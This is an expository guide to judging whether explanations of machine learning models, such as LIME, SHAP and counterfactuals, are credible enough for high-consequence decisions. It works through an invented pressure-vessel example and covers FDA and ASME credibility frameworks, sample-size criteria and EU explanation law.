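# How to judge whether machine learning explanations are credible enough for high-consequence decisions

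## Explanations of machine learning models and what makes them credible

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It turns the facts of a new case into an output, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a part will break. Lenders, hospitals, courts and engineers use such models. An explanation is a statement of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Research on producing explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

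Explanations of complex machine learning models can be wrong. They usually come from a second piece of software that probes the model and summarises the results, and the summary may leave out a factor that mattered or include one that played no part. Such an error matters little for a film recommendation, but when an engineer uses the explanation to choose which part to inspect, it can lead them to the wrong part. People who rely on an explanation therefore need reasons to believe it that are separate from their reasons to believe the model. Even an accurate model can come with a false explanation, and people often discover that a model is bad by reading a correct explanation of it.

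### Models and the explanations people give of them

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. The opposite is a black-box model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by a company. Under this definition, even a simple formula is a black box to outsiders if the company that owns it keeps it secret. The boundary is not sharp, since Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with one light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, because researchers had made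 that claim about the attention mechanism, a component of language models, and later work cast doubt on it.

A local explanation explains a single output, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, regard this as the only distinction on which the field agrees. They also distinguish between models that are explainable from the start and post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model after training. Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, which means they only need to feed inputs to the model and read its outputs, so they work on any model.

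### An invented pressure vessel

An invented example, which describes no real plant, will serve for the calculations. An operator has a model that estimates the risk that a pressure vessel, a tank holding gas or liquid under pressure, will fail. The model takes three yes/no features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: thin wall ($a$), vibration ($b$) and old age ($c$). Its formula is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6ab.$$

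The operator withdraws a vessel from service when $f$ exceeds 0.2. Age does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the output. Vibration appears only in the product $ab$, so it adds risk only when the wall is thin. The case to explain is a vessel with all three features, $a = b = c = 1$. Its risk is 0.9, so the operator withdraws it.

The model is interpretable to anyone who can see this formula. But if the operator can only enter features and read off risks, the model is a black box to the operator. The reader, who knows the formula, can check any explanation of the model against it.

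### What attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals claim

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. For the vessel, it might assign 0.5 to the wall, 0.3 to vibration and 0 to age. These numbers are measured from some starting point and don't show how the features work together. For images, an attribution is a map that highlights the influential regions. Longo and colleagues mention a map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult". The map doesn't show whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile made the difference.

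A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either near one case or across all cases. Offering one as an explanation amounts to claiming that the two models give similar outputs. It doesn't follow that they work in the same way, though people often assume so. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores even if the original never uses it. COMPAS is secret, and Rudin does not claim to know what it computes, only that the surrogate could not show it.

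A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the outcome, though they concede that several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, since some facts are easier to change than others. A counterfactual describes how the output depends on the input facts, without revealing the model's internal logic or requiring knowledge of what causes what in the world. For the vessel, if the wall were sound, the risk would fall to 0.1 and the vessel would stay in service. Removing the vibration instead would lower the risk only to 0.3, which is still above the limit.

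### How LIME works

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a surrogate close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case $x$ as the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $G$ is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example the number of features that $g$ uses. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$:

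$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the case, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the case remain in the copy, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy becomes less similar to the original.

The procedure follows from the formula:

1. Switch off randomly chosen parts of the case (words in a text, patches in an image), thousands of times over.
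2. Run the black box on every altered copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Select a small number of features and fit a linear model to the weighted records. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For tables of numbers, the first step is different. *Assessing the Accuracy of ML Explanations for Model Credibility* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that draws new rows from a normal distribution and reports each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

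For the vessel, there are only eight combinations of features, so we can use them all. If we weight them equally for simplicity, instead of by distance as LIME does, the best linear approximation is $g = -0.05 + 0.5a + 0.3b$.

| Thin wall | Vibration | Model's risk $f$ | Surrogate's risk $g$ | Withdraw, going by $f$ | Withdraw, going by $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | no | no |
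| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | yes | yes |

The surrogate correctly gives age zero weight and gives the wall more weight than vibration. But its estimate is off by 0.15 in every row, and for a vibrating vessel with a sound wall, that error moves the estimate across the limit for withdrawal. A sum of separate terms cannot express that vibration matters only when the wall is thin. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge more generally that there may be no faithful linear explanation when the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users the estimate.

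### How SHAP works

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, also produces a sum of one number per feature, but it starts from conditions that the numbers must meet. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the explanation as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present. The numbers must add up exactly to the model's output for the case (local accuracy), and an absent feature must get zero. The remaining condition concerns changes to the model: if a feature comes to contribute more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its number may not fall. Lundberg and Lee show that only one set of numbers meets all of this, the Shapley values of cooperative game theory:

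$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the feature's average contribution over all these orders.

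In the vessel example, an absent feature counts as 0, so the starting point is a sound, still, newer vessel with a risk of 0.1. If the wall is added before vibration, it raises the risk by 0.2, to 0.3, and vibration then adds 0.6. If vibration is added first, it contributes nothing, and the wall then adds 0.8. Each sequence occurs in half of the six possible orders, so the wall gets $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$, vibration gets $(0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3$ and age gets 0. Together with the starting 0.1, these add up to 0.9, as local accuracy requires. The linear surrogate happened to have the same coefficients because the formula is so small, but it reached only 0.75. Lundberg and Lee attribute such failures to LIME's use of rules of thumb to set its weights. Their Kernel SHAP runs the same sort of regression with different weights, which force the surrogate to agree with the model when no features are present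 and when all are, and which make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so analysts have to decide how to represent its absence. They usually borrow values from other cases. *Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter, does this for a flat whose predicted price is €310,000 when its description includes a ban on cats. Replacing the ban with the entry from a randomly drawn flat that allows cats raises the prediction to €320,000, so in this draw the ban contributed −€10,000. Averaging over many draws gives a steadier figure, and the starting point is then the average prediction. If each of the vessel's features occurs in half the fleet, independently of the others, the average risk is 0.35 and the shares become 0.325 for the wall and 0.225 for vibration. Both pairs of shares are correct, but the earlier pair compares the vessel with a sound one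 and this pair compares it with an average one. An attribution is hard to use if its starting point isn't given.

Independence is a strong assumption. Smith and colleagues plotted LIME's samples for a standard data set of flower measurements and found that they broke the correlation between two features, so LIME was testing the model on flowers that do not occur. SHAP's formal definition avoids this by averaging only over cases that share the known features, but it can then give a share to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose that half of the fleet is old, that all the old vessels and no others have thin walls, and that vibration affects half of each group. Knowing a vessel's age now reveals the state of its wall. The shares are 0.15 for the wall, 0.25 for vibration and 0.15 for age, even though age is not in the formula. The figure for age correctly describes what age reveals about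 the output, but reading it as evidence that age enters the calculation would be the same mistake Rudin found in the reading of COMPAS.

*Machine Learning Models Explanations as Interpretations of Evidence* (Rizzo et al., 2025) splits an explanation into evidence, such as a number extracted from the model, and an interpretation, which is the meaning people attach to it. The 0.15 is sound evidence, but "the vessel's age helped to condemn it" is an unsound interpretation of that number.

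### Credibility, trustworthiness and trust

Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, has spent decades judging when to believe computer simulations, and its researchers now apply some of the same terms to machine learning. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Credibility is the technical basis, which consists of evidence about the data and evidence from verification (checking that the software solves its equations correctly), validation against reality, and uncertainty estimates. A model is trustworthy when its biases are known and people can interpret or explain its behaviour. Trust is the state of a decision maker who uses the model's outputs in the decision.

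Acquesta argues that credibility leads to trustworthy models, and that trustworthy models may establish trust, but that a person's trust in a model does not guarantee that anyone has established its credibility. Habit, time pressure or an attractive chart can lead someone to trust a model just as evidence can. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) reach a similar position from the sociology of trust. A user can trust a model without being able to anticipate its behaviour, and they call trust unwarranted when trustworthiness is not what produced it. They add that trust is always trust in a particular commitment, so someone who says "I trust this explanation" must also say what they trust it for.

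Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model to work well in the real world, even though it wasn't credible. After they saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, three did. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the change. But the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, which a second look at the photographs alone seems unlikely to explain.

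In that experiment the explanation was right, and the students were right to believe it. In other cases, someone has to check whether the explanation is right. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) applies the Sandia vocabulary to explanations, whose credibility is in question because they only approximate a model. It assigns the question of credibility to the model's developers and the question of trustworthiness to the decision makers. It also proposes maturity levels that grade how thoroughly a team has gathered and reviewed the evidence.

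### Fidelity, stability and fitness for the decision

Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it matches the model. If the operator's software displayed "Withdrawn because of old age," an engineer who has seen old vessels fail would find the explanation convincing, but it would be false. It would also be dangerous, because someone who believed it would expect a newer vessel with the same thin wall and vibration to pass, when the model gives that vessel 0.9 as well. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to reflect the model's reasoning.

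Human opinion cannot measure an explanation's fidelity, or how well it matches the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Evaluators have to check fidelity against the model itself, and the available scores are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating these scores an open problem, since they rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

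Perfect fidelity is unattainable because, as Rudin argues, an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and because the user doesn't know which, the user can trust neither the explanations nor the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the premise but conclude that fidelity should be a matter of degree, with some methods faithful enough for certain tasks or certain regions of the input. Which conclusion is right depends largely on whether anyone can tell where the errors fall. The vessel's surrogate is wrong in one known case, vibration with a sound wall, and an operator who knew that could work around it. Finding that case without the formula would take work.

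Stability is how little an explanation changes when it is generated again or when something that should not matter is changed. Smith and colleagues report a defect in LIME and SHAP, which can produce different explanations for the same input. One possible cause is the random sampling that both usually rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the idea to similar inputs, which should have similar explanations if the model treats them alike. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing it proves little, since software that gave the same explanation for every input would also pass.

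An explanation is fit for a decision if it answers the question on which the decision depends and helps people decide better. One can judge this only for a stated context of use, meaning the question, users, conditions and limits for which the explanation is meant. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things a person affected by a decision may want: to understand it, to contest it, or to learn what would change it next time. Suppose the vessel's operator wants to know which single repair would return it to service. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3 are exact, but an operator relying on them might start with vibration if that is the cheaper repair. The risk would then fall to 0.3, and the vessel would stay out of service. The counterfactual about the wall answers the operator's question directly.

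An explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its fidelity to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

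## Stating the decision and justifying a black-box model

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on how it will be used, so a team should write down the decision that the explanation will support before running any tests. Otherwise, people who have already seen the results can easily pick a question that the explanation happens to answer well.

The record needs at least five entries. For the vessel they might read as follows.

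| Entry | Pressure vessel |
|---|---|
| The decision | Which single repair to make on a withdrawn vessel |
| Who makes it | The maintenance engineer; the safety manager can overrule |
| The question for the explanation | Which repair would bring the model's risk down to 0.2 or less? |
| The harm if it misleads | The vessel stays out of service longer, or returns to pressure with a thin wall if nobody runs the model again |
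| Other evidence | A measurement of wall thickness and a log of vibration |

The question that the explanation must answer needs the most care. It should be as specific as "Which single repair would bring the risk down to 0.2 or less?", which has one answer that anyone who can run the model can check. The question "Why did the model withdraw this vessel?" is too loose a test. It has several correct answers, including the Shapley values and the counterfactual about the wall, so almost any explanation would pass.

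Writing down the harm often reveals a simple precaution. If the plant requires someone to rerun the model after every repair, a misleading explanation can waste time and money but can't by itself put a thin-walled vessel back into service.

To complete the context of use, the team also has to state the limits within which the answers hold: which vessels, which versions of the model and the explanation software, and what training the users have. Evidence that an explanation works for steel tanks of one design is only weak evidence that it works for tanks of another design.

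### Who is asking

People may need quite different explanations of the same output. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) sort these needs along three dimensions, which they call source, depth and scope.

The source of an explanation is where its information comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision and keeps that process's meaning, as when someone reads off the branches of a decision tree. Sheh and Monteath call post-hoc explanations rationalisations and place them at the opposite end of a continuum from introspective ones.

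Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the model used the features of the case. It may only identify the features that counted, or it may also show how they counted. A model explanation also covers how the training data and background knowledge produced a model that behaves this way. Sheh and Monteath illustrate the difference with a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that triggered the error is an attribute explanation. The people in charge would also want a model explanation of what in the training led to the error, because it may help them predict where else the robot will make the same mistake.

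Justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, while teaching concerns the model's behaviour more widely. Sheh and Monteath classify "how far would this feature have to move to change the decision?" as a teaching question because the answer describes a boundary between decisions.

Applied to the vessel, the dimensions give each person a different specification.

| Person | Question | Source | Depth | Scope |
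|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the model learn a false pattern, and where else will it show? | Introspective where possible | Model | Teaching |
| Operator | Which repair returns this vessel to service? | Either, if tested against the model | Attribute, showing use | Teaching |
| Worker stationed beside a vessel | Why is this one still in service, and is that reason wrong? | Introspective where possible | Attribute, showing use | Justification |
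| Auditor | On what grounds does the model really decide? | Introspective | Model | Both |

Sheh and Monteath discuss only two applications, user experience and forensic or compliance work, and the auditor's row follows their account of the second. For forensic or compliance work, they advise extreme caution with techniques that cannot readily supply introspective explanations. They are far more lenient about user experience. They suggest that a service robot that took a surprising route may do better to give an explanation the user will accept than a true one, provided it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. That may be harmless for a service robot, but the vessel's operator will act on the explanation in cases nobody has yet observed, where a rationalisation can fail without warning. Sheh and Monteath also point out that users may be unable to tell rationalisations from introspective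 explanations, so whoever supplies an explanation should label which kind it is.

An introspective explanation can also be useless. A printout of every weight in a neural network comes from the decision process itself, but Sheh and Monteath note that nobody can understand it except for the most trivial problems. An auditor who demands the true grounds of a decision therefore needs more than access to the code.

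### How consequence and influence set the evidence

Engineers who simulate medical devices already have a procedure for deciding how much evidence a model needs: V&V 40, the verification and validation standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), ties the credibility a model must have to model risk, which combines model influence (how far people rely on the model as evidence) and decision consequence (what follows if the decision is wrong). According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard guides engineers in deciding how rigorous their verification and validation must be. It does not explain how to carry out that work.

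*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the standard to two contexts of use for plates that mend broken ribs. In the first, the manufacturer has changed a design and relies on simulation alone, using a model validated against bench tests of the old design. In the second, the manufacturer also bench-tests the new plates, and the final decision rests mainly on those results. The simulation has much more influence in the first context, so it needs stronger evidence there, even if the software is the same.

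In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar procedure for AI models that drug companies use to support claims about safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
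4. Plan how to establish the credibility of the model's output.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The first three steps borrow from V&V 40, which ASME wrote for models based on physics. FDA illustrates them with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to identify trial participants at low risk of it. Those participants could go home after dosing instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone having the reaction at home without treatment, so the consequence is also high, and FDA rates the model risk high.

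In the other case, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. That lowers the model's influence, and FDA rates the risk medium.

The extra measurements don't change the consequence, because FDA defines consequence by the overall decision, regardless of how anyone uses a model to reach it. FDA recommends weighing both the severity of the harm and its probability. A company can lower the model risk by adding independent evidence, but it can't argue that the harm is smaller because the model is good.

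These ratings remain matters of judgement. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) also uses these two factors and covers machine learning. Where influence and consequence differ, it allows a company to base the overall rating on whichever matters more, as long as the company gives its reasons. Two careful teams could therefore rate the vial system differently.

FDA wrote the seven steps for a model's output. They don't require feature attributions or any other kind of explanation, although FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and asks companies to describe how they developed the model. To extend the steps to explanations, the team also has to ask how far the decision rests on the explanation. When the operator withdraws a vessel because $f$ exceeds 0.2, the model has great influence on the decision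 and the explanation has none. When the engineer then chooses a repair, the explanation may be the main evidence. The team should rate the two uses separately, because an explanation that needs no testing for the withdrawal may need a great deal for the repair.

The seventh step allows several responses when the evidence is insufficient, and each can be adapted to explanations. The engineer can also measure the wall, so that the decision depends less on the explanation. The team can test the explanation more thoroughly, or add a control such as running the model again after the repair. It can change the explanation method or the model. It can also reject the proposed use, or narrow it and start again.

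FDA's seven steps are still a proposal. In mid-2026 the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance containing them as a draft, and in July *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, in the trade publication Drug Discovery News, listed it as awaiting finalisation. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. M15 became final in June 2026, but it does not replace the AI draft. Both are guidance, which FDA does not enforce as law. A team can use the seven steps as a sensible order of work, but it can't cite them as a settled rule.

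### Whether a black box is needed

A team can avoid much of the difficulty if it can use an interpretable model. In a 2019 journal article, Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions it usually should. One of her reasons is that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, but she also gives others.

She denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. When the data are tables of meaningful features, she reports, complex methods often do no significantly better than simple ones once analysts have prepared the data well. People who can read a model also notice and correct errors in the data, which may improve the final accuracy. She also argues on theoretical grounds that many problems have a large number of different models that predict about equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include one that a person can understand. This is a reason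 to search for such a model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for a given problem.

Her best-known example is again COMPAS, a secret score that may draw on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as accurately. But rearrest is hard to predict by any method, so a more complex model has little room to do better. The comparison is weaker evidence about images, sound or text, where a model has to construct its own features from raw data. Rudin thinks accurate interpretable models may exist there too, though her claim is more tentative than the one about tables. She describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

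Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a milder rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives. The milder rule is easier to apply because it only requires a comparison, whereas the stricter one requires somebody to find the interpretable model first, which Rudin acknowledges can take considerable computing and expertise.

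Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, agree that life-critical and mission-critical systems should use highly interpretable models, partly because someone wrongly denied parole or a loan by a model can't easily appeal the decision if they can't see the calculation behind it. But they would use interpretable models and post-hoc explanations together rather than choose between them, with a decision tree to show the whole logic and Shapley values to explain one person's result.

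They also show how explanations can help find flaws in a black box during development. They trained a complex model to predict credit card default, and Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. An analysis of its errors showed that this reliance often made the model miss defaults among customers whose latest payment had been on time. The explanation thus helped to show that the model should not be trusted. Two of the three authors worked for H2O.ai, a company that sells machine learning software, which may have made them more hopeful about such tools than Rudin is, but their advice on high-stakes systems is close to hers.

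A different reply to Rudin is that a good record can be enough to justify a black-box model. Hall and colleagues recall that financial firms used neural networks to detect fraud, and trusted them when they performed well, years before reliable explanation methods were widely available. Fraud teams see many transactions and soon learn which were fraudulent. A plant that loses one vessel in ten years has too few failures to build such a record, so the argument is weakest where failures are rare and severe.

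Goode and colleagues at Sandia take a position between these. They do not want to force anyone to use an interpretable model, but a team that chooses a black box must explain why a more complex model is better. The team doesn't have to justify a low-consequence use in which the model has little impact. The higher the stakes, the stronger the justification must be, and it must be rigorous when a high-consequence decision rests on the model. This seems the most workable of the three rules because it puts the burden of justification on the people who want the complexity, while leaving room for cases where the complexity saves lives.

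A rigorous answer starts by stating the decision. For the vessel, the rule "withdraw if the wall is thin" gives the same decision as the full formula for all eight combinations of features. If the operator only needs to know which vessels to withdraw, the formula adds nothing. It is useful if the operator also has to rank the withdrawn vessels by urgency, because then the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 matters. The team still has to compare both the rule and the formula with actual failures, because they could agree with each other and both be wrong about real vessels.

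For a fair comparison, developers should give both models the same data and comparable care, then run a final test on cases not used to develop either one. If they spend months tuning a neural network and an afternoon on a decision tree, the gap in performance will reflect the difference in effort.

Suppose that on 1,000 such cases the black box is right 920 times and the tree 910 times. The black box alone is right in 40 cases and the tree alone in 30. The gap is one percentage point, and its standard error is about

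$$\frac{\sqrt{40 + 30}}{1000} \approx 0.0084,$$

or 0.84 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.6 points in the tree's favour to 2.6 points in the black box's favour. The test has not shown that the black box is better, but it hasn't shown that the two are equal either. If a gap of two points would mean missed failures, the team needs more cases. It should also count missed failures and needless withdrawals separately, since equal accuracy can hide very unequal harm.

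Interpretable models still need checking. People can't grasp a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though they can inspect every branch, and they can misread a small tree. If the team still prefers the black box after comparing it with interpretable models, it has to show that the model's explanations are good enough, which requires a standard that the explanations could fail to meet.

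### Setting a criterion that can fail

A good criterion for explanations specifies an error, the highest tolerable rate of that error, and the number of cases needed to decide whether the rate is acceptable. "The explanations seem reasonable to our engineers" is a poor criterion because almost any plausible explanation would meet it. FDA's order of work helps because the team writes the plan before it sees the results and has to report any departure from it.

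For a high-consequence use, a natural error to count is a reversed decision, where someone who acts on the explanation chooses differently from someone who knows what the model actually does. For the vessel, the tester enters it into the model with the recommended repair made and checks whether the risk falls to 0.2 or less. If the risk stays above 0.2 but another available repair would have lowered it enough, the explanation has failed.

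Say the team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of explanations reverse the decision. Let $p$ be the true rate of reversal. If the test cases are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all pass is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

A method with a rate of 5% or more should have at most a 5% chance of getting through. The chance is greatest when $p$ is exactly 0.05, so the team needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

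So 59 cases must pass without a single failure. For a limit of 1%, the same steps give

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 cases. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same numbers, 60 and 300, and is easy to do in one's head.

The 95% confidence describes the procedure, meaning that a team that always works this way will pass an unacceptable method at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular method is acceptable may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the method was to be good before the test.

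The test also often rejects good methods. A method that reverses only 1% of decisions has a 55% chance of passing 59 cases in a row, so it fails almost half the time. A team that can test more cases may allow one failure in 93, which gives the same protection against a 5% rate and raises the good method's chance of passing to 76%. But the team has to choose that plan at the start. If it begins with 59 cases, sees one failure and then accepts the method if 34 more cases all pass, a method with a 5% rate passes about 7.5% of the time. Trying several methods increases the risk further. If ten methods each reverse 5% of decisions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 59 cases is about 39%.

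The calculation rests on assumptions that the team should write down next to the result:

- The cases are a random sample from the stated context of use. Cases that the developer picked because they were easy to explain don't count.
- They are independent. Fifty-nine readings from one vessel are closer to one case than to 59.
- The model, the explanation software and its settings stay the same throughout.
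- The tester can recognise a reversal every time.

The last of these is often the hardest to meet. Running the model again settles the question for the vessel. But when the explanation is of why a neural network called a scan suspicious, a tester may be unable to check it without changing the scan into an image unlike any real one.

An overall error rate can also hide a group for which the explanation always fails. The vessel's linear surrogate is wrong only when a vibrating vessel has a sound wall. If such vessels make up 2% of the fleet, the surrogate satisfies the 5% limit and has about a 30% chance of passing a test of 59 random cases, yet it misleads the operator about every one of those vessels. A team that suspects such a group should test 59 cases from that group separately.

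Whether 5% is low enough depends on the consequence rating. A 5% limit would allow 100 reversals a year for an operator who makes 2,000 repair decisions. That might be tolerable if each reversal wastes an hour and somebody always runs the model again. If each could put a thin-walled vessel back under pressure, the operator would need further evidence before acting on any of the explanations, because even the 1% limit would allow 20 reversals a year.

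## What laws and regulators require of explanations

The law may already set part of a team's criterion for explanations. Some rules are more binding than others. Courts can enforce statutes and EU regulations. Agencies issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law or what they expect to see, and a company can usually depart from that guidance if it meets the law in another way. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

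The strictest binding rules concern credit and automated decisions about individuals. They require an explanation to match how the company actually reached its decision, but none specifies how to measure the match or how often an explanation may be wrong.

### Automated decisions about people in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding across the EU, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025.

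A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this explanation was factually wrong.

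The Vienna court's expert listed what CK would need to understand the score: her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check that information, the company would also have to supply scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify it. It pointed out that a company could otherwise give false information.

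The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes fidelity part of the legal duty. If Dun & Bradstreet's profiling differed from the equal weighting it described, the company had to explain how the real profiling reached its result. It could not satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the system did not excuse it from explaining.

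For profiling of this kind, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

CK could not run the model, and the ruling did not require that she be able to verify an explanation for it to count as meaningful. If the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A false explanation can still come to light, but usually only after someone complains and an authority or judge examines the system.

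The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when an employee signs the refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the court's earlier SCHUFA judgment. The court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

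### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act is also binding law, but much of it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, under which an AI system can also be high-risk. The dates below follow FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the amended text.

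| Provision | Whom it serves | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | People who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | People affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 on its face | Does not apply |

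Article 13 sets out the duties of a provider (the company that supplies the system) to a deployer (the organisation that uses it). Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

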